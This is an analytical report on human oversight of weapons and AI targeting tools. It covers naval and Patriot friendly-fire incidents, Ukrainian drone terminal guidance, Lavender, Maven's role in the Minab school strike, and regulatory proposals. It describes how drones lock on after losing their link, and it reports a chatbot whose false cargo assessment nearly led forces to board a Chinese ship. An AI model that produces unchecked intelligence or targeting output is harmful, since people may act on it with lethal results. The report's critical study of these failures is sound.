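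### Training, backup and the captain's decision

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the causes as too little training together, too little cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and if necessary stepping in, when someone else is making a mistake.

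The investigation found that the crew of Gettysburg were short of time, but that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Just after it happened, however, Fortune (2024) had reported that Houthi attacks sometimes gave sailors only seconds to decide.

Eyer, who wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources, gives examples of how backup may have failed. He writes that one operator on Gettysburg received a friendly IFF reply from the jet that was later shot down. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier announced over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly but did not insist.

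If these claims are right, the group had the correct answer in at least three places and the captain never took it in. This resembles the loss of teamwork in the earlier stress experiments, and suggests that adding people to check a weapon's targets will not help much unless they can interrupt the person about to fire.

Investigators placed most of the blame on Hodges and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he had poor situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that some of the earlier decisions that had limited his options were beyond his control.

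The investigation judged Hodges against all the information available to him. That is a demanding standard, because information can be available on a ship without reaching its captain. Fogarty applied a more lenient standard in 1988. He found that Rogers had acted prudently given the reports he received, the short time he had and his belief that his ship was in danger, even though the ship's computers had the aircraft's correct altitude.

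Fogarty's standard makes it easy to excuse a captain whose crew gives him bad information, even if he has done little to get them to speak up. The standard applied to Hodges could lead investigators to blame a captain for not using facts he had no practical way of learning. Much of the evidence needed to tell whether that happened to Hodges may be in the redacted pages.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, also took some of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the strike group's equipment problems and limited proficiency. Eyer argues that the Navy tends to blame captains because this discourages questions about everyone else. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved Hodges of his post in January 2025, which does not necessarily mean that it fired him. The Washington Times notes that he left after a normal two-year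 tour and that the redacted report gives no reason for his departure.

### Stress and fatigue on Gettysburg

The investigation found that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the sailors on watch to understand what was happening. These factors probably include stress, since the sailors had been defending the group against missiles and drones shortly before. But the phrase is vague, and this finding is much more tentative than those about equipment and training.

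The evidence on fatigue is weaker still. A Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online states that, according to the investigation, the crew's fatigue may have played a role. The article does not give the sailors' hours of sleep or explain how fatigue affected the decision. The watch change also complicates the explanation, because those who had just come on duty had presumably had some time off, while the captain may have been awake much longer.

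A separate investigation from the same deployment was firmer about fatigue, concluding that it had led maintenance crews on Truman to cut corners before a cable failed and another Super Hornet crashed in May 2025. This shows that fatigue was a problem in the strike group, but those crews worked on a different ship, nearly five months later, and had no role in identifying aircraft.

### Software fixes and new training

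The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. An official told reporters that the problem with how Aegis handled IFF affected ships throughout the fleet. Eyer makes the more serious accusation that the Navy delivered Gettysburg's software with known faults and did not tell the crew, leaving them to depend on IFF and Link 16 messages that sometimes got stuck in the computer. The official's statement supports Eyer's claim that the software was faulty, but not his claim that the Navy concealed the faults. It also fits Ding's argument about software procurement.

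More than 30 US surface warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, so if many had the fault, it cannot by itself explain why Gettysburg shot down a jet. The ship's lack of practice with the group, the watch change and the belief that the aircraft had landed probably also mattered. But the other ships may never have faced the same combination of events. Gettysburg was also not the only ship to have a near miss. In February 2024, a German warship fired at an American drone by mistake and missed only because of a technical fault.

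The Navy has also begun 15 training initiatives. The money and the number of initiatives show that the Navy took the shootdown seriously, but not that its crews have become better at catching such mistakes. To test that, the Navy could disable IFF partway through exercises without telling the crews, then count how many crews notice and how many fire on a friendly aircraft. The test would be especially useful if repeated during a watch change.

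### Comparing the causes

The table sorts the causes by how well the public record supports each one.

| Cause | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Weak support for overtrust; the crew misread or overlooked correct data | Strong support; the watch believed faulty systems were working |
| Training | Not a leading explanation | Strong support for too little practice with the group, though its effect is hard to measure |
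| Workload | Good support; a gun battle and less than four minutes to decide | Good support; an attack, a watch change and a helicopter landing |
| Stress | Plausible; Fogarty inferred it from the crew's errors | Possible, with few public details; fatigue has even less support |
| Equipment | Disputed; the system worked as designed, but its displays were hard to use | Strong support; IFF and Link 16 were both faulty |

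Expectation affected both crews but does not clearly belong in any one row. People on Vincennes expected an F-14 and appear to have misread evidence that it was something else, while those on Gettysburg expected no more friendly aircraft and the equipment that should have shown them otherwise had failed. Teaching crews to be more sceptical of their equipment might have helped on Gettysburg, but it could have given people on Vincennes another reason to discount the aircraft's correct height.

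Accounts of what caused a shootdown and who was responsible can also change as an investigation proceeds. In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. Early accounts blamed air defences, but later reports attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. A pilot who fires on another aircraft makes a different decision from a crew supervising a missile battery, with different sensors and usually with much less help. The early accounts are therefore not enough to count the losses as a failure of automated air defence. An official finding would need to establish who fired, what that person expected to see, whether IFF was working, and whether the shooter believed it was.

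## Reports from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Investigators could study the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns closely because they involved only a few crews and a handful of missiles. In Ukraine, crews launch attack drones every day, some costing as little as $400. By the end of 2025, officials credited drones with more than 80% of the enemy targets destroyed there, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security publication. Armies don't investigate every time such a cheap drone hits the wrong target, so we know much less about how drone crews make decisions.

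### How a drone attacks after losing its radio link

Many of the drones are first-person-view drones, which carry a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the video and steers by radio until the drone hits something. The radio link is often weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low enough for hills and trees to block the signal and enemy jammers may be close. The pilot can lose the video a few hundred metres from the target.

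*Terminal guidance* lets the drone fly this last stretch by itself. The pilot places a marker on a target in the video, such as a truck. Software on the drone records what the truck looks like, finds the same pattern in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. The software needs only the camera, so jamming the radio does not stop it. But it can lose the truck in smoke or start following a similar shape nearby.

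The pilot still finds the target, judges whether it is military and chooses when to lock on, but may not be able to change the decision afterwards. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away and flies at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to arrive. If the link fails and a civilian walks up to the target during those 20 seconds, nobody can call off the attack.

This drone is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot selected the truck. A drone that flew to an area and attacked any vehicle its software recognised would be one. The Cipher Brief reports that full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine. Most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy to steer the final approach to a target, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions.

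### Why a pilot might use the feature or avoid it

Jamming gives pilots a strong reason to lock on. Pilots who expect to lose the link will usually miss without the software, so it may be sensible to use it even if they think it fails half the time. Where the link is good, steering by hand lets the pilot aim for a weak point or turn away at the last moment. Some crews can avoid jamming by using drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which keeps the pilot in control until impact.

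Poor reliability is a reason for caution, especially when the software has to find the target. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk says that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front, so he has little reason to understate what they can do. The same article in Air Force Times also cites the risk of collateral damage as a reason for caution among Ukrainian drone companies.

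Matviyuk's estimate does not cover how often a drone hits a target that a pilot has already marked. A pilot may recognise a hidden gun from wheel tracks or a scout's report and mark it, though the software may then struggle to follow a gun that blends into the trees. If Matviyuk is right, the software is weakest at finding targets without a pilot, which is the task that would make the drone an autonomous weapon.

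The pilots themselves are in extreme danger. The Cipher Brief reports that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has hunted Ukrainian forces well behind the front since 2024, and that one brigade said it lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Evacuating the wounded takes 24 to 72 hours. Frontline units are typically at only 50–60% of their authorised strength.

These losses give Ukraine a reason to buy more autonomy, but they don't clearly give a pilot a reason to lock on, because the pilot is no safer if the drone flies its last 20 seconds alone. Moving the pilot farther from the front would help more. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants to take drone operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. The first step would remove much of the fear while leaving a person to choose each target. On the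 ground, Ukraine has already used remotely controlled armed robots to hold frontline positions for 45 days.

Pilot losses could affect the decision to use terminal guidance by changing who flies. The end of an attack is hard to steer by hand, so a beginner probably gains more from the guidance than a veteran does, and a brigade that has just lost most of its pilots will have many beginners. Beginners may also lock on more readily because they are less confident in themselves. Fatigue could also make pilots lock on more readily, since marking a target takes less sustained attention than steering into it, but a tired pilot is also more likely to mark the wrong thing. To test these predictions, researchers would need flight records showing each pilot's experience and hours on duty, and whether jamming left the pilot any choice.

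A pilot with a clear picture and a working link has fairly good control until the weapon locks onto the target. The pilot sees the target directly, which the Patriot crews could not, and can refuse to attack by not placing the marker. The pilot's authority in practice depends on the orders. If a commander has already identified the truck and told the crew to hit it, refusing means disobeying an order, which is harder than just not placing the marker.

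### Drone interceptors and long target lists

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is closer to the self-defence systems on warships. It detects and destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cost more lives than letting the interceptor act under supervision and preset rules.

This argument is persuasive where only drones are flying. Destroying a harmless drone by mistake is usually a minor loss, while missing an attacker may kill people, so the threshold for firing should be low. The argument is weaker where helicopters or other crewed aircraft share the airspace, as they did around the Patriot batteries in 2003. The commander who decides where and when to activate the interceptor may then have more influence over whether mistakes happen than the operator watching it work.

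The Avengers system, by contrast, leaves the attack to people. It analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. The Cipher Brief asks when people checking so many results start to approve them without proper scrutiny, and presents Ukraine as evidence that human oversight is already weakening.

The number of detections alone does not establish this. If each check took three minutes, checking 12,000 detections would take 600 hours, or a 40-hour week for 15 people. An army could assign that many people if it considered the checks important, and not every detection leads to a proposed attack. It would be more useful to know how many people check the detections, how often they reject the system's identification, and how often those rejections are correct.

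### Lavender in Gaza

The clearest allegation of rubber-stamping comes from Israeli intelligence officers, whose account of the Lavender system was published by *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, summarises the officers' main claim that early in the war, Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

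One officer told *+972* of spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. This check could catch only targets who were not men. If Lavender marked 100 people and was wrong about ten of them, nine of whom were men, the officer would remove one name and approve the nine men marked by mistake. Spending longer would help only if the officer also looked at the evidence behind each mark.

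The 10% figure is the share of Lavender's marks that were wrong, so about 90% were right, compared with 28% of the ship's "hostile" labels in the earlier example. Under the same formula, that accuracy would justify an attack if killing the wrong person were less than nine times as bad as missing a militant. But the formula covers only the person marked. *+972*'s sources said the army often bombed people at home, so even a correct mark could lead to the deaths of relatives and neighbours.

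The officers' behaviour is also poor evidence of how much they trusted Lavender. *+972* reported that about two weeks into the war, the army gave general permission to adopt Lavender's lists after checking a sample by hand. An officer who distrusted the system could still have followed this procedure and approved every name, because the army had already accepted the error rate.

Stress may have made some officers trust the system more. One described having more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a grieving soldier, and told *The Guardian* that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. This is one person's explanation, given afterwards, but it suggests that fear and grief can lead people to rely more on a machine by making them doubt human judgement, including their own.

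The Israeli military rejected the account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Officers could still have spent only 20 seconds on a target despite that rule, so the denial does not fully answer their account. But their testimony cannot show how common such short reviews were. Records of how long each review took, and how many of Lavender's marks officers rejected, could help resolve both points.

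### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The United States began its war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, from satellite images to intelligence reports, and helps staff turn them into strike plans. Military Times reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes.

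Maven generated "hundreds" of sets of coordinates in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times, so it may not have found all 1,000 targets. Its effect on the speed of staff work is clearer. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026, with reporting by Bloomberg) cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who said that much of the work of preparing a target list took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

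Maven is a decision-support system, and the available reporting does not establish that it attacked anything on its own. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both statements could be true even if human control was only nominal, because neither covers what that person knew or how long they had to decide.

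### Old data and the Minab school

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the total at 182.

The building had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by about 2017. By 2018, painted walls, a football pitch and play markings were also visible. The school had its own website.

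The US targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to that database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but no one corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

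Outdated data were a problem long before Maven. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data for places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and updating critical targets in North Korea took more than a year. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge of the strike, thinks the missile went to the coordinates it was given. Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame.

Outdated data can explain how the school got on the list, but not why nobody removed it. The two main accounts of the review point to different mistakes.

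Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI. These personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it is not clear why. If this is right, they showed automation bias and, in Lee and See's terms, misunderstood the system's purpose.

Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if Maven worked exactly as its contract required, users could have expected it to do more and relied on it too much. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that such misunderstandings are not unusual.

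CNN's sources describe almost the opposite mistake, in which commanders ignored a correct warning from a machine. According to the sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, databases warned senior commanders that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays CNN's report, adds that the alerts were part of the platform used to develop targets.

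Both accounts could be true if the staff preparing the list and the commanders approving it saw different information. The warnings might also have appeared on so many old entries that they did little to help anyone tell the school from a real base. The remedy depends on which account is right. Palantir has since given Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and point out inconsistencies. The change should help staff who had wrongly assumed Maven already did this, but not if commanders under time pressure keep overriding the alerts.

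An often-quoted accuracy figure for Maven also has little bearing on Minab. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In poor conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Those data are old, and they measure how well the software recognises objects, whereas the error at Minab was already in the database.

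### Who could have stopped the Minab strike

The press accounts suggest that information and authority were in different hands.

| Person or group | What they knew or could have learned | Chance to stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | The site had changed | Very little; the remark never reached commanders |
| Staff preparing the list | An old classification, contradicted by available satellite images | Could have questioned the site, but had minutes for work that once took hours |
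| Specialists in preventing civilian harm | Would normally have mapped civilians and buildings nearby | None; nobody involved them |
| Senior commanders | That much of the intelligence was old, according to CNN's sources | Full authority to remove or delay the target |

The Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the school site. Officials involved in the inquiry attribute this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the teams out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, but mapping the civilian surroundings was part of the teams' job.

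Commanders can also order *target vetting*, an optional check of the intelligence behind each target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip this for the opening day of a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that Central Command vetted targets before the war. So either the school was not vetted or the vetting did not work.

Adding reviewers might not have helped if they all started from the same entry. A lawyer reading a justification based on the old classification could agree that a naval base is a lawful target without checking whether the site was one. An independent check would have needed a recent image or a search for the school's website.

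The commanders seem to have had more opportunity to refuse than the Patriot and Gettysburg crews, because no missile was approaching and the United States chose when to begin the war. They were under pressure because an order for an overwhelming attack shortened the time for finalising targets. The workload therefore resulted largely from decisions by people who had the power to reduce it.

In a harsher conclusion, a United Nations fact-finding mission held that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. The finding concerns what the attackers were obliged to check, so it could be correct whether or not they trusted Maven too much.

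The Pentagon's inquiry has not settled whether they did. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April 2026, and in May Cooper told Congress that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding the report until at least 3 November. The Pentagon had not given a cause as of 22 November, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 2026, in Russian), which drew on The Atlantic.

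### The Chinese ship

In another case from the same war, officials apparently caught an AI-assisted mistake in time. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reported that US forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

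Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the details from CNN's report. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Officials discovered the mistake when they checked the report more closely just before the planned operation.

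Some parts of CNN's story have more sources than others. Four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Two also said aircraft were already in the air, according to Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026). Only one source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not respond to CNN's questions.

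The later articles all rely on CNN's report, so they do not independently confirm it. It is reasonable to think that something like this happened, because several sources described the preparations. How close the operation came to starting a war is much less certain.

Keating writes that the case appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right about the analyst, but we do not know what the analyst checked or whether contrary evidence was easy to find. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that long before AI, bad officers failed to question or explain their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

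The report looked like any other intelligence report, and the officers who received it treated it as one. They did not know that anyone had used a chatbot, so they could not adjust their trust in it. A note that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted them to check sooner.

They also had time, because a cargo ship moves slowly and a boarding takes preparation. Someone looked again, and someone had the authority to stop the operation. If the false report had been about an approaching missile, someone might have fired within a minute. But the check came so late that it may have depended partly on luck.

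### Anonymous sources and official records

Most of what we know about Lavender, Minab and the Chinese ship comes from anonymous sources. Cohen notes that the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after a leaked agency assessment contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Soldiers and analysts who saw this would have reason to fear for their own jobs if they described a mistake under their own names.

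Anonymous sources can establish that an event probably happened, especially when several people with direct knowledge describe it separately. They are less reliable about why it happened, because they may be protecting themselves or their organisation. An officer at Central Command might prefer to blame Maven, someone close to Palantir might prefer to blame the database, and an intelligence official might prefer to blame the commanders. Readers do not know who is speaking, so they cannot easily allow for these motives. They also cannot tell whether CNN and Bloomberg relied on some of the same people.

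Official investigators would have access to sworn statements and computer records, but their conclusions also need checking. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes an Army report on an attack that killed six American soldiers in March. The Associated Press obtained the nearly 400-page report in December. It concludes that the Army made "every effort" to prevent deaths, but some soldiers' sworn statements in the report describe shortcomings and concerns about security. More than 50 pages are blank.

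For Minab, the statements and computer records may therefore be more useful than the Pentagon's summary of them. The Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant images and intelligence after a noteworthy strike, but as of early July nobody had asked it to review this one, according to Cohen. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this review.

Maven's logs would be the best evidence of whether people over-relied on it. They could show when the school entered the list, whether an alert appeared, who saw it, and how long that person spent on the target. Investigators would also need to know how many other sites reviewers removed before the first strikes. Removing 200 sites but missing the school would mean that reviewers were exercising judgement and made a terrible mistake. If they removed none, the approval step may have changed nothing,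 even if a commander's name was recorded for every target.

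## Rules, training requirements and proposed remedies

US rules on autonomous weapons set many requirements for how the military designs and tests the weapon, but very few for the condition of the person using it. The main source of these rules is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

### What the US directive requires

The central rule of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that the 2023 revision kept this wording, which has been central to the US position in the United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the wording as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "operator" but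 not an appropriate level of judgment. A commander could therefore argue that they had exercised their judgment before launch and that nobody needed to watch the weapon afterwards.

The other duties are more specific.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Display | Make clear what the operator does and what the system does, show the system's status, and give clear steps for turning functions on and off |
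| Training | Certify that operators have had training in the system and the rules for using it, and review that training periodically so that they understand the system's limits |
| Testing | Test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test later changes |
| Time and area | Complete attacks within the limits that commanders and operators intend, or else stop or ask the operator |

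The display rule addresses the kind of confusion over launcher settings that led to the F-18 shootdown.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. But supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are exempt if they target objects and not people. This exemption appears to cover most of what Phalanx and Patriot do, so the kind of weapon with the best-documented accidents does not need the senior review, though it still has to meet the training and testing requirements. A drone that guides itself to a truck its pilot has selected is also exempt, because the directive classes it as semi-autonomous. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need. The directive covers only weapons,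 so it probably does not apply to targeting software such as Maven.

The directive does not mention workload, fatigue, stress or trust, though its definition of failure includes "faulty human-machine interaction". A tester could decide that realistic conditions include a crew at the end of a night watch, but a tester who used only rested crews could also claim to have followed the directive.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. The memorandum also orders a training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed,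 but does not specify how much time a person should have to do so.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That could be consistent with the chapter, which is about future systems.

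The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* (in Russian). This warning comes closer to addressing trust than anything in the directive. NDTV reports that the doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

### British policy and the UN talks

British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", according to the Australian Army website The Cove, which cites the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (November 2024). A broader British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. None of these phrases mentions workload, fatigue or trust, and a government could use all of them to describe either a careful review or a two-second veto.

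Britain may be considering a looser policy. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* (72news.ru, in Russian) mentions in one line a Financial Times report that Britain might let AI choose targets in war. This secondhand mention is too brief to establish what the government proposed, or whether a person would still approve each attack.

International rules are at an earlier stage. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. Before the November 2026 review conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *UN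 talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also reports.

The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. States have still not agreed on how much operators must know about a weapon, what training they need or how long they should have to decide whether to use it.

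### Practice with failures and certification of crews

Instructors can let crews practise handling failures by inserting wrong labels, missing IFF replies and ghost tracks into simulated watches. The experiments suggest that people check a machine more when it has sometimes been wrong. But after 2003, Army crews trained on incidents like the Patriot shootdowns kept making mistakes in situations they had not practised. Instructors can simulate only the faults they know about, and simulating too many could teach a crew to switch off a weapon it needs.

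Crew certification would also be more informative if it recorded how many faults the crew caught in practice of this kind. Under the directive, the services are to certify that operators have had training. The crew that shot down the Tornado would have met that standard, since the British summary describes them as "fully trained".

Suppose the standard requires a crew to catch at least 90% of wrong labels. A test with ten wrong labels is too short, because a crew that catches only 90% still has about a one in three chance of catching all ten. To be 95% confident that a crew meets the standard, the examiner has to insert 29 wrong labels and see the crew catch every one, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05.

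An examiner could present all the faults in an afternoon, but the crew would soon expect every label to be wrong. Presenting one fault a week during ordinary watches would be far more realistic, but it would take more than six months, and some of the crew may have moved to other jobs by then. The certificate should therefore probably cover fewer kinds of fault, expire quickly, and include at least some tests in which tired crews also have to answer a radio.

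Hawley estimates that it takes at least 5,000 hours to become an expert. That much training is worth paying for only if the Army then keeps people in the job. More hours of routine watching might also make the crew trust the weapon more without making them better at catching its mistakes.

### Certification of the weapon before purchase

*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 proposal by the US advocacy group ARI, would have Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for a military AI system. The developer would have to show that the system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A document called a *model card* would list the system's training data, the conditions in which it works, its known failures and the uses for which it is unsuitable.

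ARI favors acting this early because a crew cannot fix a badly designed weapon. Its example is Maven, whose image recognition was at first trained only on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the software was of little use for monitoring refugees there until its developers added images of Ukraine. Users could have learned of this limitation beforehand from a model card. Patriot crews could also have learned from one that their system sometimes mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which testers knew but operators did not.

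Certification is less effective at catching rare mistakes. Patriot crews shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition sorties in 2003. To be 95% confident that a new system had a lower rate, testers would need more than 60,000 friendly flights without a wrongful shot. They could run that many only in simulation, and a simulation leaves out anything its designers did not think of. Certifying a system before the contract also means certifying an early version, which can miss faults in later ones. The IFF fault on Gettysburg was in a ship that had just been through years of modernisation.

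The public may have no way to check the result of a weapon's review under the directive. DefenseScoop (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not comment on how the review process applied to any particular weapon. Crews may not be able to check the result either. The West Point cadets trusted an adviser more when told it was well tested, although it was no more accurate. A certificate that overstates a weapon's reliability could therefore do more harm than no certificate.

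ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo that adds pressure to approve counter-drone weapons faster. It calls for legal reviews within ten days and bars a military service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed. It also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay. The Pentagon reissued the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

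The case for speed is reasonable, because a base without a working defence may lose people while the paperwork is completed. The memo also says that delivering a weapon is a success only if operators have the training to use it lawfully and safely. But units with the same weapon can have very different air traffic. A review that was sound for a remote base may be wrong for one near an airport, so it would matter a great deal whether the two count as the same use.

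### A five-second minimum

ARI also wants a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond faster would be exempt. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation and gain little after about seven.

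These figures come partly from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Drivers watch a familiar, mostly visible road, whereas an air-defence operator sees a symbol and may have to ask someone else what it represents. ARI also argues that at ten seconds or less, as in its account of the Patriot shootdowns, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless, and if so, five seconds is too short to make that difference meaningful again.

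Much of ARI's evidence that supervision fails comes from Patriot, a defensive system that the exemption would probably cover. An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target, which was four times the proposed minimum but enough for little more than checking that the target was a man.

ARI accepts that operators need more than time. They also need training, a good display and commanders who expect them to question the machine. The more valuable part of its proposal may be the default, which would require commanders to justify letting a weapon attack without approval. At present, a commander can simply select automatic mode if the weapon and the orders allow it.

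### Fewer targets per operator

A limit on targets per hour would protect the time needed for each check. If a proper check takes three minutes, one operator can make 20 an hour, but 20 is too high a limit because targets do not arrive at regular intervals. Even if they arrive at random and average only ten an hour, there is about a 39% chance that another will appear during any three-minute check. In an attack they arrive in clusters, which makes interruptions much more likely.

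The evidence for setting the limit at a particular number is poor. In the tornado experiment, doubling the number of drones reduced the attention each one received but did not clearly change how people used its advice. The case for a limit rests more on the fact that people cannot check a target properly without enough time.

Limits on an operator's workload suit planned strikes, where commanders can add staff or attack later. In air defence, the enemy decides how many missiles to send. Once the operator reaches the limit, the crew must either let the remaining missiles through or allow the weapon to fire unchecked. The rule would need to settle which to do before the attack, so that an overloaded operator doesn't have to choose.

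### Showing the system's uncertainty

A display could replace the word "hostile" with a probability. In the earlier ship example, an operator who saw "28% likely to be hostile" would have much less reason to fire than one who saw only the label. But the figure would have to rise to 89% during the attack, and the computer may not detect that an attack has begun.

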